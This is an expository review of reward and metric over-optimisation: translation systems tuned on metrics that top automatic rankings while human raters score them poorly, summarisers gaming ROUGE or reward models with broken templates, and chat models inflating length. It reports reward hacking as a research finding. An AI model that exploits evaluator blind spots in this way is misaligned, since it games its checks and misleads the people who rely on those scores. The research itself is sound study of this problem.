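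| Direction | System | AutoRank | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| English to Estonian | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| English to Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 78.8 | 2 |
| English to Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 87.1 | 2 |
| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 88.7 | 1 |

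The size of the drop varied a lot by target language. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked second in translation from English to Russian and Czech, and it shared the top group for Italian and Korean. But from English to Egyptian Arabic it scored 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was also the best system in the constrained track, where it won 10 language pairs. This track is limited to models with openly released weights and at most 20 billion parameters. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine of the Serbian translations, including the human one, and found only 15 segments without errors. Seven came from Gemini, five from Shy-hunyuan-MT and three from the human translators. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it supports Shy-hunyuan-MT's good result and gives little sign that the system had learned to write bad text.

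### How AutoRank combines its metrics

AutoRank used five scores in 2025. Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, graded translations without a reference, following the GEMBA-ESA instructions. MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL scored them with a human reference, and CometKiwi-XL scored them without one. Kocmi and colleagues combined these kinds of metric because they tend to fail in different ways. For example, a quality estimator can overrate fluent text in the wrong language, so the GEMBA-ESA instructions name the target language.

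The five scores have different scales, so the organisers first averaged each metric over all segments and then normalised a system's average x:

z = (x − median) / (maximum − 25th percentile)

The median, maximum and percentile are calculated over all systems in that language pair. Leaving the weakest quarter out of the denominator prevents one broken system from shrinking the score differences between the good ones. AutoRank is the unweighted average of the five z values, rescaled linearly so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

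Applying this formula to the published scores for Egyptian Arabic shows how Shy-hunyuan-MT came first there:

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT, score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, z | Gemini 2.5 Pro, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
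| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, but the three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by larger margins, which put it ahead in the combined automatic ranking. The human raters gave Gemini 60.6 points and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2.

Reward gaming alone probably does not explain that gap. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety the task called for, an error that quality estimation metrics would likely fail to detect. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organisers ran without tuning it for the contest, also got only 2.0 points from the raters, but its AutoRank was 9.9, compared with 1.0 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. Tuning on metrics can evidently lift a system to the top of the automatic ranking without correcting a defect that makes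 its translations nearly worthless to the raters.

Command A entered the contest in its ordinary form and as CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Human raters judged both versions in eight language pairs, and CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight. Its human score was higher in six, rising from 76.4 to 82.6 for Czech, for example, and slightly lower for Czech to German. For Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6 while AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1, so a developer with only the automatic scores could not have distinguished this result from the one for Czech.

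### Why averaging did not remove the bias

Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained using GRPO with two reward signals, XCOMET-XXL (a larger version of the XCOMET model in AutoRank) and a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five scores therefore closely resembled a reward signal, though none was identical to one. The organisers had hoped that GEMBA-ESA would reduce the advantage of systems that re-rank their outputs with metrics, but they note that some entrants used it directly as a reward.

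The organisers suggest that this training signal may explain the gap between the two rankings, but they did not test this. The individual scores only partly fit that explanation. For both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, the two judges scored Gemini slightly or clearly higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so most of Shy-hunyuan-MT's advantage came from the trained metrics. Two of those, MetricX and CometKiwi, were not part of the reward that the organisers describe. Either training on XCOMET also raised scores on these two metrics, or Shy-hunyuan-MT already produced the kind of translation that all three score highly.

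Averaging metrics removes only the errors that differ between them. The organisers warn that learned metrics often correlate strongly with one another, and that entrants may have optimised their systems for LLM judges as well. On single paragraphs, however, the metrics disagreed a good deal. When the organisers sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten equal groups by score, at least two metrics differed by four or more groups in 56% of cases. These disagreements partly cancel out over a whole test set, but a preference shared by several metrics does not.

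Some of the disagreement between metrics and people is unrelated to optimisation. The speech texts in the contest came from automatic transcripts with recognition errors, and a system that used the recording to correct an error could lose points for departing from the transcript. The human rankings are also based on noisier judgements for some languages than for others. Annotators' scores for the same segments had a correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese.

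The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. They could afford to evaluate about 18 per language pair, so they first took the eight best-ranked constrained systems, then filled the remaining places in rank order. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result. A bias towards metric-tuned systems could therefore exclude a better competitor from human evaluation.

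### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues, all of whom worked at Unbabel, call the underlying problem metric interference: the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system and evaluates it. In ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores the output h(x) of a system h, usually with a reference r. Under interference the output itself depends on a metric M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ may be M itself or a metric with similar biases. The interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR, and indirect when M′ influences the model's weights through the training data or a reward. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

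To test indirect interference, researchers trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations picked from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by their score on CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. On each metric, a model trained on data selected with that metric or a close relative scored best or nearly best. But most other metrics rose too. From English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi raised even BLEU, from 21.7 to 26.2. Filtering therefore seems to have brought real improvements, although the biased scores make it hard to tell which filter was best.

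Their experiment with direct interference used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel. The model produced 20 candidates for each source text, and MBR decoding with a metric selected one. The table shows English-to-Chinese results on the WMT 2023 test set. MetricX is an error score here, so lower is better.

| Evaluated with | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
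| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| XCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX, with reference | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

A difference of more than one COMET point would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this estimate is too high when a system uses COMET to choose its translations. The word-overlap scores fell by several points, but these scores also penalize paraphrase, so the drop does not prove that quality fell.

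To separate interference from real improvement, the researchers compared changes in COMET and chrF on individual translations. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion-parameter one, an improvement that involved no metric, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. With COMET-based MBR, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of translations and diverged for roughly a third, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling. COMET scores rose even for translations whose chrF score stayed the same. The system-level disagreement therefore came from a minority of the translations.

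Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from the 2024 contest. For a given difference in human score, COMET scored Unbabel's system, which had used COMET for MBR, more favorably than GPT-4, which had not. The two systems differ in much besides decoding, so this comparison isolates the effect less well than the Tower-v2-7B experiment, but it uses human ratings, which chrF cannot replace.

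### Why a related metric is a poor check

Evaluating with a second metric helps little if it shares the first metric's biases, as Kovacs and colleagues had already found. COMET and BLEURT scores of individual translations correlate at 0.75. Selecting translations with BLEURT shifted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same way as selecting with COMET, but less strongly. The averages in the table don't show this, because the average COMET score fell slightly under BLEURT selection. In the other three directions the researchers tested, selecting with either metric raised both scores.

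An LLM judge may not be independent either. Pombal and colleagues also selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, and InstructScore, a language model that explains the errors it finds. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 grade from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with InstructScore likewise raised the InstructScore score and lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge also rated the other's selections slightly above the greedy output, while COMET and chrF both rated them below it.

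The 2024 contest is a more practical test because it has human ratings for Unbabel's system, which is known to have used COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduces the human comparison between that system and its competitors. COMET did about as well as XCOMET and MetricX, so switching to either would not have made the ranking more accurate.

### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

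The researchers' remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET's score would have been without interference. It trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. The training requires translations from at least one system that did not use COMET, but no human ratings. MintAdjust then predicts a COMET score for every translation in the contest and uses these predictions for the ranking.

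If a translation earned a high COMET score by exploiting a feature that only COMET overrates, its other four scores should be ordinary and the prediction based on them lower. The correction is incomplete because those four scores may share some of COMET's bias. Ideally, they share less of it, and their remaining biases partly cancel out.

Pombal and colleagues measured success with soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value pₕ for one system being better than the other, and the same test on the metric's scores gives pₘ. The measure averages

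1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

over all pairs. A metric thus loses credit both for preferring the wrong system and for being much more or less certain than the human data justify. The researchers counted only pairs that included Unbabel's system. The right-hand column below restricts its opponents to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
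| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| AutoRank, with the four other metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust's advantage over uncorrected COMET is only 0.0001 across all opponents. It is larger against strong opponents, where the order matters most, but still small. The gain on individual translations is equally small.

The researchers got a larger improvement by using only metrics that need a reference and training the predictor on every other system in the contest, which raised accuracy over all opponents to 0.866. AutoRank also improved with these metrics, to 0.834. The 0.866 figure is the best of many combinations they tried on the same contest data, so it probably overstates the accuracy to expect in a new contest.

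MintAdjust also requires the evaluator to know which metric interfered. The WMT24 organisers could have met this condition, because Unbabel's use of COMET was known. The condition would be harder to meet for a system like Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose reward combined a trained metric with an LLM judge, because few other metrics would be unrelated to both.

### The 2026 contest

For 2026, the organisers changed the procedure instead of trying to correct the scores. In its call for entries, WMT (2026) announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic-metric results and would not use metrics to drop weak systems. People would judge every entry except obviously broken ones, though the organisers might also leave out the worst unconstrained systems if there were too many. To make this affordable, they planned to choose dynamically which translations raters would see. They also planned to use contrastive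 evaluation. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the resulting findings paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

With these changes, AutoRank no longer influences which systems people judge. The changes also remove the preliminary ranking that had made the gap between automatic and human rankings visible in the two previous years, and it remains unclear whether metric-tuned systems still do better with metrics than with people. The organisers recommended the 2025 constrained systems as starting points for new entries and offered a tutorial for the best of them, Hunyuan. A team that fine-tunes such a model may inherit behaviour that a metric once rewarded, even if the team uses no metric itself.

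Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an automatic metric in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. Machine translations that people had corrected received an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch received 13.3. This gap could reflect real quality or a bias toward text that began as machine output. A middling rank for human translators is not suspicious in itself, since the 2025 raters placed the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Kim and colleagues leave the question to the official human evaluation.

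LLM judges now do some of the work that COMET and related metrics used to do. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes Cohere's entry, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge translations instead. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that generates several candidates for each segment, has LLM judges compare them in pairs, and selects the one with the most votes. In tests on the 2025 contest data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. If an evaluator then relies on a similar judge, the interference will be as direct as it was with COMET in 2024.

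## Summaries trained on ROUGE and on human preferences

The translation contests compare finished systems, so they show a gap between metric scores and human judgements only after optimisation has ended. Summarisation researchers have measured how such a gap grows as optimisation gets stronger. They first trained summarisers on the word-overlap score ROUGE, and later on reward models fitted to people's choices between summaries.

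### High ROUGE, broken sentences

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model at Salesforce to summarise news articles. They trained it first with maximum likelihood, then with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. For each article, they compared the score of a sampled summary with that of a greedily decoded one, which served as the baseline for the update.

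A third version mixed the reinforcement learning loss with the maximum-likelihood loss, as Yan and colleagues later did to stop training on BLEURT from producing hotel reviews. The reinforcement learning loss had a weight of 0.9984 to compensate for the large difference in magnitude between the two losses.

Paulus and colleagues then showed people the summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

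| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. The model trained on a mixture of the reward and maximum likelihood had a smaller ROUGE gain but scored better than the maximum-likelihood model on every measure.

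The most common readability problem was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. For an article reporting that the racing driver Jenson Button missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix, the reward-only summary begins with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", followed by the single words "In" and "And". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the maximum-likelihood summary and 44.0 for the mixture's.

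The arithmetic of the score probably explains these fragments, though Paulus and colleagues did not test this. They used the F1 version of ROUGE. If a summary of a words and a reference of b words have m matching words, then

F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Adding one word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. At an average ROUGE-L of 39, a chance of about 20% is enough. A stray "in" may well have that chance, and ROUGE does not penalize the broken grammar. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

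The mixture restored the grammar but not necessarily the facts. Its summary of the same article is readable but claims that Button was someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. A follow-up on the same news data, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), left the reward-only model out of its comparison because of that model's poor readability, despite its high scores.

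### A reward learned from comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with a model of human preferences because ROUGE misses paraphrase. They used Reddit posts that included a one- or two-sentence summary by the poster. Paid labellers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The team collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

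The team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices and then trained a summariser with PPO, using the reward model's score minus a KL penalty as the reward. They added the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Moderate optimisation for human preferences worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of cases. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but most of it remained after the team corrected for length.

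ROUGE agreed with the labellers about which summary was better in about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the gains from human feedback with openly released models and found that the gains grow with model size.

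### Where preference turns

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a series of policies, each with a different KL coefficient, and labellers compared summaries from every policy with the reference summaries.

At first, the labellers' preference rose with the reward model's prediction. It then levelled off and fell while the prediction kept rising, until the policies that the reward model scored highest were the ones the labellers liked least.

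The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point. For summaries of around 50 tokens, this is 5 nats per token, so a typical token had become roughly e^5, or 150, times as probable as it was at the start. One of its summaries is of a post from someone wondering whether 28 is too old to take up gymnastics. The reference summary contains only that question. The policy's summary describes a man who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. It also contains three question marks, a complaint about harm to his progress "academically", and a vulgar plea at the end to change a "policy" that has nothing to do with gymnastics.

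Another post, about a workplace, got almost the same sentence, with a few nouns changed and the same misspelling, "postponees". The policy had evidently found a template that the reward model scored highly regardless of the post. No labeller had ever compared such a summary with a normal one. BLEURT's universal translation was similar, but the summary template still varied a little with the input.

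The team also compared ROUGE with reward models as a criterion for best-of-n selection. As n grew, human preference for the selected summaries peaked earlier and at a clearly lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. The reward models, trained on people's choices, were therefore a better proxy and could be optimised further before they failed.

### Two formulas for the curve

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements, so it is expensive to study how the curve's shape depends on the models and the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against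 a proxy and measure the gold score as often as they liked.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0 by definition. Broadly, α determines how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers found both formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

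Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

As an invented example, if α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for a proxy under best-of-n, the peak is at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches 4 nats with 147 samples.

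| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The first ten samples bring more than four fifths of the possible gain. Drawing too many does little harm, because the gain disappears only at d = 4, which would take some 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning has no similar natural check on d, and Stiennon and colleagues' worst policy, at 250 nats, had a d of almost 16.

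The peak is also harder to predict for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If the true ratio is 3.0 and a developer estimates 3.3, the predicted peak falls at a value of d that is 35% too large and a KL divergence that is 82% too large. Under best-of-n, the same 10% error would shift the peak's d by only 10%.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can't be compared by KL divergence alone. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

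Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started out better and had less to gain.

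### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise in a proxy cannot produce this decline. Let the proxy be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score s then has an expected true quality of

s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If the error has a third of the variance of the true quality, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has a true quality of 3 on average. Answers with higher scores are still better on average.

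True quality can fall only if the proxy errs more systematically on high-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to covariate shift, since a rule such as "longer is better" may hold only for answers like those in the proxy's training data. The gymnastics summary fits this explanation well.

### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence about summaries than the fame of their formulas suggests. Their models followed many kinds of written instructions, and a "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. The proxies were built on the same family of networks as the gold model, so the two could share errors that people would notice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup also leaves out labellers who choose something other than what they really want.

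One of their printed examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000, it was a long-winded definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The researchers include the example to show that single questions don't follow the average trend. It also shows that the gold model can score a poor answer above the usual solution, so some of the improvement measured in these experiments may not have been real.

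The general rise and fall is much better supported than the exact formulas, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern has held across training methods and model sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) returned to Reddit summaries to study methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Quality still declined when the policy moved too far from its starting point, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL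 divergence, fitted about equally well, and their best-of-n formula has that shape. The data therefore confirm that quality peaks but do not show which formula describes the peak. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty is the standard protection against this decline, and Gao and colleagues tested its effect. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty coefficients including zero. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whether or not the run used a penalty. The penalty made the run converge sooner, so it had about the same effect as stopping early.

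The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore turned the penalty off in all their other experiments.

This result came from one pair of models, and the researchers warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the starting point, even without a penalty. If the result holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak but can't raise it. The penalty also doesn't show where the peak is, so someone has to judge the output at several distances from the starting point, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did.

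Replacing the reward model during training looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer split the distance d into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, the final score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gain is βd, and with k rounds it becomes βd(1 + log k). Two rounds would raise it by 69% and four by 139%. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. These figures are projected from the formula, and the projection must fail at some point because the formula breaks down at very small distances.

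### How much optimisation the data can bear

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the problem as choosing among many answers whose true rewards are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The only information about those rewards comes from M comparisons. With a KL budget of K, they prove that no method can gain more than

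σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further movement away from the starting policy brings nothing, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 10%.

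A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With error-free labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained between 97% and 99% of the variation and fitted clearly better than a straight line or a square root. A plain logarithm was almost as good, at 99.0% compared with 99.2% for the smallest proxy, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the rapid decline in returns.

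The theory better explains why the true reward stops rising than why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the average true reward given everything the comparisons reveal, and optimising this proxy harder never lowers the true reward. Real reward models are worse than this ideal on unfamiliar text. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy and, like Gao and colleagues, used a model as the true reward.

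### Averaging several reward models

Developers can average several reward models, just as they combine translation metrics, to make the reward harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using the Reddit summaries among other tasks. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the human comparisons, with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models at each of three sizes.

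The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement. The training comparisons evidently don't determine how a reward model scores summaries unlike those in its training data, so the outcome depends partly on the random seed.

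Averaging five reward models removed some of the resulting errors. When a single reward model selected the best of n summaries, a larger T5 model acting as judge preferred the selected summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the average of five reward models that shared their pre-training, and to 90% with the average of five pre-trained separately. Taking the median, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, made little difference.

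In reinforcement learning, when the reward came from a single model, the judge's score often fell as the training reward rose. With five separately pre-trained models, this happened only at the smallest model size. But the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. When the researchers used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, which had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which stronger optimisation made the summaries worse. They collected no human ratings, so the size of the benefit to readers is unknown.

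Some faults survived the averaging because all five models shared them:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
- The same summaries copied more. The longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post also doubled.
- On a separate task, where the reward measured whether a news summary agreed with its article, the summaries became shorter and left out most numbers.

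Averaging translation metrics in AutoRank had the same limitation. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help against a shared error either, because the models' scores agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that shared errors are typical of text far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate the same slight preference.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the true reward of a policy trained on their average approaches the best possible value, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. The result doesn't cover errors that the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates two kinds of shared error. Errors that raise the scores of all answers to a prompt equally are harmless because they don't change which answer scores highest, but a policy can still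 exploit errors that depend on the answer, however many models are averaged.

Models from different developers should have less in common than five copies of T5. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which four language models, from Alibaba, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. The reward was the average log probability the four models gave to "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the judges was the model in training, which may have made the average easier to exploit, but the other three did not change, and including them did not prevent the decline.

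## Chat answers that grow longer or more flattering

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries too hard for human preferences, they got nonsense that any reader would reject. Preference training usually changes chat answers in ways that readers tolerate or even like, such as making them longer or quicker to agree with the user. Either change can improve an answer, so it is hard to tell when a reward overrates length or agreement.

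### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote two replies, one when prompted for a good answer and one when prompted for a bad one.

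The researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges. A rise in reward within a group can't come from length, and the rest of the gain comes from a shift towards longer answers. They also had a panel of prompted OpenAI models compare the new answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
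| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length group. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. The starting answers for Stack were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more.

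The length-only reward ignores what the answer says:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

The length-based reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, which the researchers set between 120 and 250 tokens. Models trained on this reward won about as often as models trained on the learned rewards.

Even if the judges favour long answers, that doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and still won more often than the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

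Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer agrees with the human choice 55.7% of the time, while the reward model agrees only 61.5% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It learned little from most training pairs, and its most confident predictions favored the longer answer even when they were wrong. The reward model therefore exaggerated a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

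Changes to PPO reduced the growth in answer length but never eliminated it. Penalizing length made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the standard model's answers 56% of the time.

Balancing the preference data was more promising, though inconsistent. The researchers removed pairs until, at each difference in length, longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

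### Removing length from an evaluation

AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, had the same weakness. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what this win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on an instruction x:

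P(m wins) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

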